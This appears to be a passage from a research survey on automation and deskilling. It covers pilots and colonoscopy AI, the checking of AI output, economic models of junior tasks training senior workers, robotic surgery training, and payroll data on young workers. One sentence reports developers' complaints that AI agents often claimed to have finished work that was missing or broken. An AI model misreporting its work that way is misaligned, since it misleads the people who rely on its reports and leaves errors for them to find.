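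Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study can't show how much skill they lost. An older study that Casner and colleagues cite did have a baseline. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight got worse. Office work depends mostly on cognitive skills like these.

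Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills. If so, checking would itself be a form of practice. But less attentive pilots may simply be worse at navigating, and a correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right. Pilots who said their airline's regular training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed.

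### Endoscopists before and after AI

Doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of these examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The examination date determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

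This is the result people cite most often as evidence of skill loss, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no other study with direct evidence of it among clinicians. But the comparison over time wasn't randomized, and a lot changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers had room for more patients from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

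Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations done with AI, down from 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. This gives some support to the workload explanation. If AI helps as much as earlier trials suggest, lost skill could explain the drop only if it outweighed that help. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower detection rates both with and without AI, even if doctors lost no skill.

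There are other reasons for caution. The center with the highest initial detection rate had the largest fall, which can happen after a few unusually good months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and see it as unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

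A larger study from Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward, differences small enough to be chance. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, though, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same at the end as at the start.

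Pedersen and colleagues' estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a change in the odds of detection from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31% but not a smaller one. When tested, the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill.

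Two other studies are consistent with the Norwegian one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes three years of data from a single center, where Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and improvement among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. The research team included developers of the AI system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones, but the study included only six doctors.

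The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is weak. These studies also don't quite measure monitoring ability, because they test how well doctors find growths with the AI off, while a doctor supervising the AI has to find the growths it misses.

### People who check without doing

Checking work doesn't always require doing it. Editors improve novels without writing any, and auditors sign off on accounts that somebody else kept.

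Auditors don't need to redo the bookkeeping, because they can compare a sample of entries with bank statements and invoices. They learn to do this by starting with simple audits under supervision. Editors read hundreds of manuscripts and see how readers receive many of them. People can apparently learn to monitor work by practicing judging it, if they find out whether their judgments were right. Referees for scientific journals are different, since nearly all of them do research themselves, and journals choose them for that reason.

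Whether practice like an auditor's would work for AI output depends partly on the errors AI makes. Editors and auditors mostly know the kinds of mistakes people make. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said that agents often produced plausible but wrong output. Checkers can presumably learn to recognize these patterns too, but each new model may make different errors.

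Whether people can check the work also depends on whether errors are visible in the finished product. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or so, however long it took to solve. But a contract summary that omits a dangerous clause can look as complete as one that includes it, and only reading the contract will reveal the omission. When an AI marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, the doctor can quickly judge whether a marked spot is really a growth, but to find one the AI missed, the doctor has to search the bowel as if the AI were off.

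People who check thoroughly for omissions therefore do most of the original work, so they keep the skill but save little time. They can save time by checking only what the AI produced, but then they lose the practice. The auditor's example is reassuring about errors that show up in the output or conflict with an outside record, but much less so about omissions.

### When another AI does the checking

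AI systems can increasingly check their own work or each other's. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a system that develops software largely on its own, argues that automated tools already find bugs and security problems faster than any human reviewer, leaving people to judge whether the code does what the product needs. Bainbridge did not object to automated checking in principle, and recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary.

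The cost of lost monitoring ability depends on how many errors still reach a person. Let $E$ be the number of errors that get that far in a year, $m_1$ the share that a practiced checker catches, $m_0$ the share that an unpracticed one catches, and $L$ the cost of each error that gets through. The yearly cost of the lost skill is

$$C = E\,(m_1 - m_0)\,L$$

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 contracts a year and makes a serious mistake in 50, each costing 2,000 dollars if nobody catches it. A practiced checker catches 80% of these mistakes and an unpracticed one catches 50%. Losing the skill costs $50 \times 0.3 \times 2{,}000 = 30{,}000$ dollars a year. If a second AI catches 90% of the mistakes first, only five reach the human checker and the loss drops to 3,000 dollars a year. Having someone draft contracts by hand one day a week to stay in practice would probably cost more than that.

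The result changes if the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose ten of the 50 mistakes come from misreading a new law, and the second AI misreads it too, so it catches only the other 40. If the ten it misses cost 50,000 dollars each, the lost skill costs $10 \times 0.3 \times 50{,}000 = 150{,}000$ dollars a year, even though the second AI caught 80% of the mistakes. Checks by a second model help most when its errors are unrelated to the first one's, which is less likely if the two were trained on similar data.

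The formula leaves out some situations. During an outage or a cyberattack, people may have to do the work themselves, a risk that Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, raised in response to the Polish study. In other cases, the work is judged by what a particular client wants, and a second AI may have no more information about that than the first.

Firms also have to estimate $E$, which requires people who can recognize the errors. If nobody at the firm can still tell a good contract from a bad one, there may be few reported mistakes only because nobody noticed them. A few experts who examine samples could be enough, so a firm may need far fewer skilled checkers than it once needed drafters, but it probably still needs some.

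### Checking time in an exposure score

Under the 2023 rubric, raters judge whether an LLM would at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality. That time includes checking the output, but raters don't record how much of it that takes.

Suppose the contracts assistant spends ten hours a week drafting standard contracts. An LLM now writes them almost instantly, and checking them takes four hours. This saves 60% of the time, so drafting is labeled E1 and counts in full toward $\beta$, even though four of the ten hours remain. After a few years without drafting, the assistant has become slower at spotting errors, and checking takes six hours. The saving is now 40%, below the threshold for E1. A rater who knew this would label the task E0, and the job's $\beta$ would fall from 0.44 to 0.19.

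The real saving has only fallen from six hours to four, so the score exaggerates the change. In practice the score wouldn't change at all, because raters using the rubric imagine a worker of average expertise, and the average worker in 2023 had learned to check contracts while people still drafted them. A better LLM, or a second one that catches most errors, could also cut the four hours to one, and the label would still be E1. Demirer and colleagues' chain model counts the check separately, but as a fixed cost that doesn't depend on what the checker used to do.

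Checking can also be a separate task, as it is in the assistant's job. If the firm starts using LLMs for every contract, there may be much more to check, but the task's O\*NET weight stays the same.

Raters may also misjudge checking time, since even the people doing the work can misjudge how long it takes overall. *The Kitchen Loop* cites a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time but estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster.

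## Models in which junior tasks train senior workers

Economists have recently built several models in which people become good at senior tasks by doing junior ones first, so automating junior tasks today can leave fewer capable seniors later. For example, a firm that uses an AI system to handle its contracts usually has a senior lawyer check the results, and that lawyer learned what to look for by doing the work the system now does. The first supervisors of the automated plants Bainbridge described had learned in the same way.

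Firms don't necessarily automate too much, even when automation removes training. A firm that will need seniors in ten years has a reason to train juniors now, and a junior who wants to become a senior has a reason to look for work that teaches. If both take the lost training into account, firms will automate a junior task only when the saved wages are worth more than the training. The models differ mainly in what prevents this outcome, and one model includes no such obstacle.

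### Trainees who pay through lower wages

Much of what a junior learns is useful to other employers, so a firm has less reason to pay for the training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of Goldman Sachs spending millions to train analysts whom JPMorgan could then hire away. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1964 that trainees can pay for such general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

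Suppose a trainee's work is worth $60,000 a year to a law firm, and supervising the trainee costs $20,000 a year. The firm can pay the trainee $40,000 and break even, so it loses nothing if the trainee later leaves. The trainee could earn $50,000 in a job that teaches nothing. But giving up $10,000 a year for three years is well worth it, because the trainee will then earn $120,000 at this firm or any other.

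Now suppose an AI system does the trainee's work for $10,000 a year. The same work by a person is then worth at most $10,000 to the firm, and supervision still costs $20,000, so the trainee would have to pay the firm $10,000 a year. Including the $50,000 a year the trainee could earn elsewhere, three years of training now cost $180,000 instead of $30,000. The extra $70,000 a year after qualifying covers that within three years, so a trainee with savings or a willing lender would still go ahead.

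In Becker's account, automating junior work makes training more expensive but does not lead people to train too little, because they stop only when training costs more than it is worth.

Few people in their early twenties can afford to pay to work for three years, though. Entry-level jobs avoided this problem because the trainees' work paid for their training. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does the review, the firm loses that revenue and still has to teach the associate.

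### Apprentices who can pay only with their work

In Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo's model, apprentices work in exchange for training because they don't have the money to buy it and can't simply promise to pay for it later (Kellogg Insight, 2026). The master therefore stretches out the teaching to get as much work as possible from them.

A simplified version of this bargain shows when it survives AI. Let a fully trained worker produce $G$ a year, and let $r$ be the rate at which both sides discount the future. The apprentice works unpaid until date $T$ and then earns $G$ a year. An apprentice who can already produce $x(t)$ could instead leave and earn that amount elsewhere, so the master must not teach too much too soon. The apprentice stays as long as

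$$x(t) \le G\,e^{-r(T-t)}$$

The master teaches as fast as this limit allows and keeps everything the apprentice produces. Discounted to the start, that is worth

$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,G\,e^{-r(T-t)}\,dt = G\,T\,e^{-rT}$$

The master gets little work from the apprentice if the apprenticeship is short, but a long one forces the master to hold back so much knowledge that the apprentice produces little. The best length is $T = 1/r$, at which the apprentice learns enough on the first day to produce $G/e$, about 37% of a trained worker's output.

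Suppose that AI alone can produce $A$, so nobody will pay for an apprentice who produces less. If $A$ is below $G/e$, nothing changes, because the apprentice already produces more than that at the start. If $A$ is higher, the master must teach the apprentice enough to produce more than the AI before getting any useful work in return. That leaves less knowledge to trade for work, so the apprenticeship shortens to $T = \ln(G/A)/r$. The table uses invented values and a discount rate of 20% a year.

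| | Trained worker's output | AI's output alone | Ratio | Length in years | Value to the master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | none | | 5.0 | 184 |
| Weak AI | 150 | 40 | 3.75 | 5.0 | 276 |
| Strong AI | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 203 |
| Stronger AI | 150 | 120 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 134 |

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, call this ratio the expertise leverage ratio. They mainly show that apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI whenever the ratio is above $e$ (about 2.72). Below that, training gets shorter as the master has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI can end apprenticeships. Rayo describes this as a race between one effect that reduces the master's profit and another that increases it.

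In the table, strong AI lowers the ratio well below $e$, but the master still earns more than before because AI also makes the trained worker more valuable. Stronger AI reduces the master's profit below its original level. If finding and settling in an apprentice costs 150, the master now stops hiring, even though the apprentice would gladly have paid money for the place.

In this simplified version, apprentices benefit as long as the master keeps hiring. They finish in one or two years instead of five and end up equally skilled, because the master can no longer hold back as much knowledge. A shorter apprenticeship therefore isn't in itself evidence of lost skill. The calculation also assumes that AI displaces anyone whose work is worse than its own but doesn't change the price of better work. If cheap AI output also lowers that price, the master earns less than the table shows.

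### Novices who end up with weaker mentors

Novices also compete to work for the best experts, and automation can affect who gets to learn from them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy where people spend the first half of their career as novices and the second half as experts. Novices start out identical, but experts differ in skill. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill, which is tacit and can only be learned by working together.

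Every project involves $N$ units of routine work. Machines do $I$ of them and novices do the rest, so each expert hires $N - I$ novices. If that number is above one, the best experts leave behind several people as good as themselves, while the least skilled experts can't afford novices and their methods die out. Average skill therefore rises from one generation to the next, and in the long run output grows each period by the factor

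$$1 + g = (N - I)^{\theta}$$

where $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Automating more routine work reduces the number of novices each expert hires. The novices whom top experts no longer need all find work with weaker experts, so entry-level employment stays the same, but these novices learn less and later become weaker mentors. In Ide's illustration, with $\theta = 0.5$, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do the work better and more experts can afford to operate. But growth per period falls from 30% to 10%, and after three periods output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. The discount factor Ide uses suggests periods of about ten years, so annual growth falls from 2.7% to 0.9%, and the initial gain disappears after about thirty years.

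Those parameters are chosen to show the mechanism, not estimated from data. A 2025 version of the paper included a rough calculation that automating entry-level work with AI could cut US growth per head by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. The abstract of the June 2026 version no longer includes this range, so it may no longer be Ide's estimate.

The experts in the model don't preserve enough places for novices because wages can't fall below zero. Novices would pay to work with a top expert, but they have no money, and banks won't lend against tacit skill, which they can neither verify nor repossess. A top expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore considers the savings but ignores much of what the novice would have gained. Ide proves that the resulting loss can outweigh the benefits of automation if people care enough about the future.

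Some features of elite firms fit this account. Ide reports that McKinsey accepts 0.6% of applicants and Boston Consulting Group 1%, and that junior bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week, so their hourly pay is much lower than it looks. But firms also reject applicants because they want the most able, and applicants may want the firm's name on their résumé.

Evidence that a first job has lasting effects is stronger, though none of it involves automation. Paul Oyer found in 2006 that economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterward. Jaime Arellano-Bover found with Spanish data that young people who happened to get a first job at a larger firm had persistently higher earnings. Several datasets show weaker junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI, but Ide notes that none of them tracks where those juniors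 went, which is the information the model requires.

Automation doesn't always reduce learning in this model. If machines need much less supervision than novices, an expert can run more projects at once and may hire more novices overall. Automating tasks that involve no contact with the expert, such as formatting documents, produces savings without reducing learning, because novices learn nothing from those tasks. And if an expert's attention is limited, each novice may learn more when there are fewer of them.

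### Learning that no single firm controls

Becker's answer also fails if one trainee can't change what the firm automates by accepting a lower wage. Afrouzi and colleagues assume that firms are small, that skills are useful throughout an industry, and that each firm employs many workers. A single worker who offers to work for less in return for more practice can't change the firm's decision, and the other workers would benefit without taking a pay cut. The firm also trains people who may later work for someone else. So each firm treats the rate at which people learn as given, although the firms together determine it.

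In their model, machines do the tasks up to a threshold $\tau^*$, people do the rest up to a frontier $f$, and each worker's skill grows at the rate

$$\varphi = \delta\,(f - \tau^*)$$

where $\delta$ measures how much people learn from each task they still do. Workers eventually become managers, who stop learning but use their skill, together with the same technology, to create new tasks. AI can therefore reduce learning by taking over existing tasks and increase it by helping managers invent new ones.

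When learning is strong enough, an economy can settle into either of two stable patterns with the same technology. In the first, people learn quickly on the job, so they build skill as workers for longer before moving into management. Skilled workers are then plentiful and labor is cheap relative to machines, so firms leave more tasks to people, which is why people learn quickly. In the second, people learn little on the job, so they move into management early. Workers are then scarce and expensive, so firms automate more, which leaves few tasks to learn from.

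A simplified version of the model, in which only managers create new tasks, reduces this to one equation:

$$1 + \ln Q = \frac{\varphi}{\varphi_0} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{\varphi}{d}\right)$$

$Q$ is a normalized price of the technology, $d$ is the share of the workforce that leaves each year, $\varphi_0$ is the learning rate that the formulas would give with no automation, and $\varepsilon$ measures how quickly machines get worse as tasks get harder. The right-hand side can rise and then fall as $\varphi$ increases, so two learning rates can solve the equation. With invented values of $\varphi_0 = 3\%$, $d = 2.5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, a price of 0.40 allows skill to grow at either 0.45% or 2.1% a year. Over ten years, a worker's skill would grow by about 5% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher rate.

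Cheaper technology widens the gap. If the price falls to 0.38, the low rate drops to 0.17% and the high rate rises to about 2.2%. Once the price is below $1/e$, about 0.37, the low outcome becomes full automation with no learning. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap, because very cheap technology then yields much smaller gains than it could if people were still learning. Newcomers are better off in the high-learning economy, and output net of technology costs is higher. In the numerical example, though, firms earn almost the same profit in either case, so they have little reason to notice the problem.

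The researchers propose a tax on the profits from automating existing tasks, and a subsidy at the same rate for what firms spend on creating new ones. A general tax on AI would discourage both uses. The rate depends on $\kappa$, which measures how much of the social value of having people do the work firms ignore, and on $\eta$, which describes how easily buyers switch between products:

$$\text{rate} = 1 - (1 - \kappa)^{\eta - 1}$$

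The baseline parameters imply $\eta = 4$, so if $\kappa$ were 0.1, the tax and the subsidy would both be about 27%. Nobody has measured $\kappa$. The government would also have to distinguish automating an old task from creating a new one, which may be hard when the same software does both. Afrouzi and colleagues prove that the best outcome is possible under this policy, but not that the policy rules out all the worse ones, so an economy already in the trap might need further measures to get out.

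Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It treats every task that people still do as equally instructive, but research on transfer suggests that practice mostly helps with similar tasks. It also assumes that an individual firm can't profit from being a good place to learn, yet real firms do seem to benefit, since juniors accept long hours to work for the ones with the best training. If automating less lets a firm attract better applicants or pay lower wages, part of the problem is again the kind that Becker thought trainees and firms could solve.

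### Output can fall when nobody makes a mistake

Automating junior work can make an economy poorer even if trainees can borrow freely and everyone weighs the future correctly. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show this in a model where people live for two periods and choose a career in one of two sectors. In the traditional sector, a worker earns 1 in each period and needs no experience. In the modern sector, workers must do junior tasks before they can do senior ones. People differ in how productive they are in the modern sector.

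Modern output depends on senior work $S$, junior work $J$ and an automation input $k$ that replaces junior work one for one:

$$y = S^{\alpha}(J + k)^{1-\alpha}$$

If one unit of the automation input costs $c$, a junior can't earn more than $c$ per unit of ability. In the long run, wages per unit of ability are

$$w_J = \min\{c,\ 1-\alpha\}, \qquad w_S = \alpha\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{w_J}\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

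With $\alpha = 0.6$, firms don't automate at a cost of 0.4 or more, so juniors earn 0.4 and seniors 0.6. If the cost falls to 0.3, the junior wage also falls to 0.3. The senior wage rises to $0.6 \times (0.4/0.3)^{2/3} \approx 0.73$, because cheaper junior work makes seniors more productive.

The modern career now pays slightly more in total, 1.03 instead of 1, but more of the money comes late. At an assumed interest rate of 50% over one period, or about 2% a year for twenty years, the career's value discounted to the start is $0.4 + 0.6/1.5 = 0.80$ per unit of ability before automation and $0.3 + 0.73/1.5 \approx 0.78$ after it. A traditional career is worth $1 + 1/1.5 \approx 1.67$.

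Before automation, a worker with a modern-sector ability of 2.1 values the modern career at $2.1 \times 0.80 = 1.68$ and chooses it. After automation, that career is worth only 1.65 to the same worker, who chooses the traditional sector instead and produces 2 over a lifetime rather than 2.1. The choice is sensible for the worker, who prefers earlier income, but total output counts later income in full.

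Whether the whole economy loses depends on how many people switch, because everyone who stays in the modern sector produces about 3% more. At a cost of 0.39, those who stay produce only about 0.02% more, which offsets almost none of the loss from people who leave. Asriyan and colleagues prove that long-run output always falls when automation is only just cheap enough to use, which they call "so-so" automation, and always rises when automation is sufficiently cheap. Output therefore falls for a range of mediocre technologies, and the width of that range depends on the economy.

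Output rises in the first period, because the economy still has all the seniors who trained before automation, and the newcomers who avoid junior work are immediately more productive elsewhere. Output falls below its earlier level only when the old seniors retire. Those seniors gain the most, since they receive the higher senior wage without ever having worked for the lower junior wage. Any policy that prevents the fall in output must make somebody worse off, so this model gives no simple case for a tax on automation.

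Borrowing is not a reliable remedy either. Asriyan and colleagues find that limits on borrowing make modern careers harder to finance, but also lower interest rates by reducing demand for loans. The fall in output can be larger or smaller than with free borrowing.

### What happened in industries that automated junior work

The model predicts that an industry shrinks more when automation falls on junior tasks than when it falls on senior ones. Automating senior tasks has the opposite effect on careers, because more of the pay then comes early in a career. Asriyan and colleagues tested this with US census data from 1970 to 2020 and Michael Webb's measure of each occupation's exposure to robots and software, which Webb built by comparing the text of job descriptions and patents.

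For each industry, they calculated how closely workers' exposure was related to their age in 1980. An industry counts as "junior-biased" if its younger workers were in the more exposed occupations. They then compared employment changes across industries, adjusting for each industry's overall exposure.

Employment later fell by about 10% more in industries where exposure to robots was one standard deviation more junior-biased. Junior bias was unrelated to changes in employment before 1990, which makes it less likely that these industries were already in decline. The results were very similar for software, for a different measure of junior bias, for exposure calculated from the 1990 census, and for a newer measure of robot exposure that relies on language models. The average age of workers also rose in the junior-biased industries.

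This supports the prediction about employment, but it doesn't show that people avoided these careers because the pay came later. Firms can cut junior jobs by not hiring, which is easier than dismissing older staff. That alone would reduce employment more in junior-biased industries and raise the average age. Evidence that pay had fallen for juniors and risen for seniors in the same industries would separate the two explanations better. Age is also an imperfect stand-in for seniority, and other changes since 1990, such as competition from imports, may have hurt the industries that employed many young people in routine jobs. The study doesn't measure skill, and the effects of robots and older software may be a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do much of a junior lawyer's work.

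### Where the models disagree

| Model | How people become senior | What stops firms and workers from preserving training | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker | Training that is useful to any employer | Nothing, if trainees can borrow | Training costs more but continues while it is worth it |
| Garicano and Rayo | A master passes on knowledge in exchange for work | Apprentices can't pay up front or promise to pay later | Shorter apprenticeships, which may then disappear |
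| Ide | Novices acquire their mentor's skill | Novices can't accept a wage below zero | Novices move to weaker mentors and growth slows |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | Workers learn from all the tasks people still do | No single firm or worker controls the rate of learning | Either fast learning or a trap |
| Asriyan and colleagues | A period of junior work in the same sector | Nothing | Fewer people enter the career and output can fall |

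These differences affect which government policies would work. If the problem is that trainees have no money, loans or subsidized places would help. Loans would do little in Afrouzi and colleagues' economy, where a trainee with money still can't pay the firm to decide differently. In Asriyan and colleagues' economy, a subsidy could restore output only by making someone worse off.

Most of the results above compare long-run outcomes, but firms may change their structure repeatedly before reaching them. Afrouzi and colleagues describe a model by Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) in which firms alternate between a "pyramid", with many juniors below a few seniors, and a "diamond", with few juniors and a large middle. Ide adds that the model produces hiring freezes. Presumably a firm that stops hiring juniors runs short of seniors some years later and has to start hiring them again. A researcher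 who studied such a firm during a freeze could mistake a temporary gap in training for a permanent loss.

### Other ways to become senior

These models all assume that junior work is necessary for training senior workers, or at least the best way to train them. The evidence on transfer supports only the weaker claim that related work helps. If junior work mainly helps firms identify good workers, firms that automate it need another way to choose people, which is probably cheaper than another way to train them.

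People can also practice without producing anything. A law firm could have its juniors review 200 old contracts and compare their answers with what the partners found. If each contract takes an hour and an associate's time costs the firm $100 an hour, this would cost $20,000 per person, plus the partners' time. When clients paid for the review, the same 200 hours brought in at least $80,000 at the rates Silicon Continent reports. Practice on old contracts therefore no longer pays for itself, and someone has to cover the cost. Pilots and medical students already pay for much of their training before anyone employs them, often with loans. Lenders can fund a degree because they can check whether a student is enrolled and has graduated, but skill learned by working with a partner is harder to verify. A recognized certificate for supervised practice might make that easier.

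Juniors may also have learned more from being around experienced people than from routine work. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a Fortune 500 firm to compare younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Those who sat near them got more feedback and later wrote better code. If contact matters most, a junior freed from document review by AI could sit in on client meetings and learn faster. But the firm would need a reason to include the junior, since clients who pay by the hour may object to paying for someone who only listens.

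AI might also let novices start on senior tasks sooner. Asriyan and colleagues extend their model so that novices can take senior jobs directly, though they never become as productive as those who did junior work first. Using the wages from the earlier example, suppose a direct entrant is 60% as productive as an experienced senior in the first period and 80% in the second. Before automation, direct entry is worth 0.68 per unit of ability, less than the 0.80 from starting as a junior. After automation, it is worth $0.6 \times 0.73 + 0.8 \times 0.73/1.5 \approx 0.82$, compared with 0.78 for starting as a junior, so novices skip the junior stage.

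Direct entrants produce slightly less over their lives, about 1.02 per unit of ability compared with 1.03, but prefer the career because it pays earlier. In this extension, skipping the junior stage can therefore make output fall further for a while. The extension holds the 60% and 80% fixed, but a good AI assistant might raise them. If a novice with AI were 90% as productive as an experienced senior from the first day and fully as productive later, the same career would yield about 1.38 and the lost junior stage would hardly matter. Ide similarly suggests that AI could help novices learn tacit skills by giving them many examples and guidance on demand. Whether it does probably depends on how people use the tools, as it did in the experiments on learning with AI.

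Finally, the models assume that seniors remain valuable for a whole career. Someone who starts work today would become senior in perhaps ten years, and if AI does most senior tasks by then, missing out on junior experience matters little. The loss is largest if AI takes over junior work soon and senior work much later. Young people choosing careers and firms choosing whom to train have to guess how long the gap between the two will be. If they expect a short gap and it turns out to be long, the economy will have too few seniors even without the frictions in these models.

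## What happened to training and hiring when junior work was automated

Firms that automate junior work may hire fewer juniors, and the juniors they do hire may learn less. Either can happen without the other, though people often conflate them. A law firm could halve its intake of associates and train the rest as well as before, or it could hire as many as ever and have them pass an AI system's summaries on to a partner. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck made this distinction for "gateway" jobs such as bookkeeping and customer service, from which people move up to better-paid work. AI can reduce both the number of these jobs and what people learn in them, and Heck suspects that the lost learning may matter more.

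Most of the recent numbers concern hiring. The closest study of learning took place in operating rooms, years before LLMs reached offices.

### Surgeons in training who mostly watched

Surgical residents learn by helping the attending, the senior surgeon in charge. In an open prostate operation, the resident works beside the attending with their hands in the patient, and takes on harder parts with experience. With a surgical robot, the attending sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient and can do the whole operation without the resident's help.

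*Shadow Learning* (Beane 2018) compared open and robotic surgery over two years at five hospitals and drew on interviews at 13 other teaching hospitals. Residents learned well by helping in open surgery. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane 2020) describes a typical four-hour robotic operation in which the resident would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes. If the resident made a mistake, the attending surgeon could take back control by tapping a screen. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" with the robot.

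The attendings had sensible reasons to give residents less practice, since residents are slower and make more mistakes. In open surgery, residents helped the attending in exchange for training, much like the apprentices in Garicano and Rayo's model. Once the robot let the attending work alone, letting a resident practice only added time and risk. The robot automated very little of the surgery, so a tool can remove training just by letting an expert work without a junior.

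A few residents became expert anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. Some rotated into departments where they knew more about the robot than the attendings did. Those attendings trusted the residents' elite training, let them operate more and were less able to spot their mistakes. Some residents questioned the technicians who prepare patients and pass instruments, because the best technicians had watched thousands of operations. Others took time from their official duties to record and annotate experts' work.

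These methods taught residents a lot but broke the rules. Residents who used them risked losing status and practice time, and Beane warns that the methods can cause waste and even harm. When residents operate with little supervision, patients bear some of the risk of their training.

Beane recounts a similar case from Callen Anthony's study of an investment bank. The bank had its junior analysts pull raw reports from software and pass them to senior partners, who interpreted the valuations. One group ignored this division of labor and did the analysis together. Their work was slower and contained mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. They also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes valued the same company billions of dollars apart. Juniors who only forwarded the reports would probably have missed this, so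 the bank would have lost some of its ability to check its software along with the training.

Observation and interviews can show how little the residents operated, but not how much worse they later were as surgeons. The residents also struggled partly because hospitals added robotic surgery to the curriculum without making enough time for it, and they often mastered neither robotic nor traditional surgery. In an article for Robohub, Beane says the data covered only one robot system and mostly urology, the specialty with the most experience using it. Departments with less experience may have trained residents even less well.

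### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by the 2023 $\beta$ scores from GPT-4 and tracks employment by age.

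Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

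Firms mostly reduced junior employment by hiring less. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. Base pay hardly changed, even for new hires. In Becker's model, trainees would offer to work for less to keep their places. There is little sign of that, although wages may be slow to adjust.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other things that might have hurt young workers:

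| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the last two estimates are imprecise enough that the true gap could be zero. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from books, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if something else hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure includes harm that AI didn't cause. The payroll data aren't enough to tell which is right.

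The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey (2 points) than in the ADP sample (13 points). The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points, but differ for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average, and young people they turned away may have found work at firms outside the sample.

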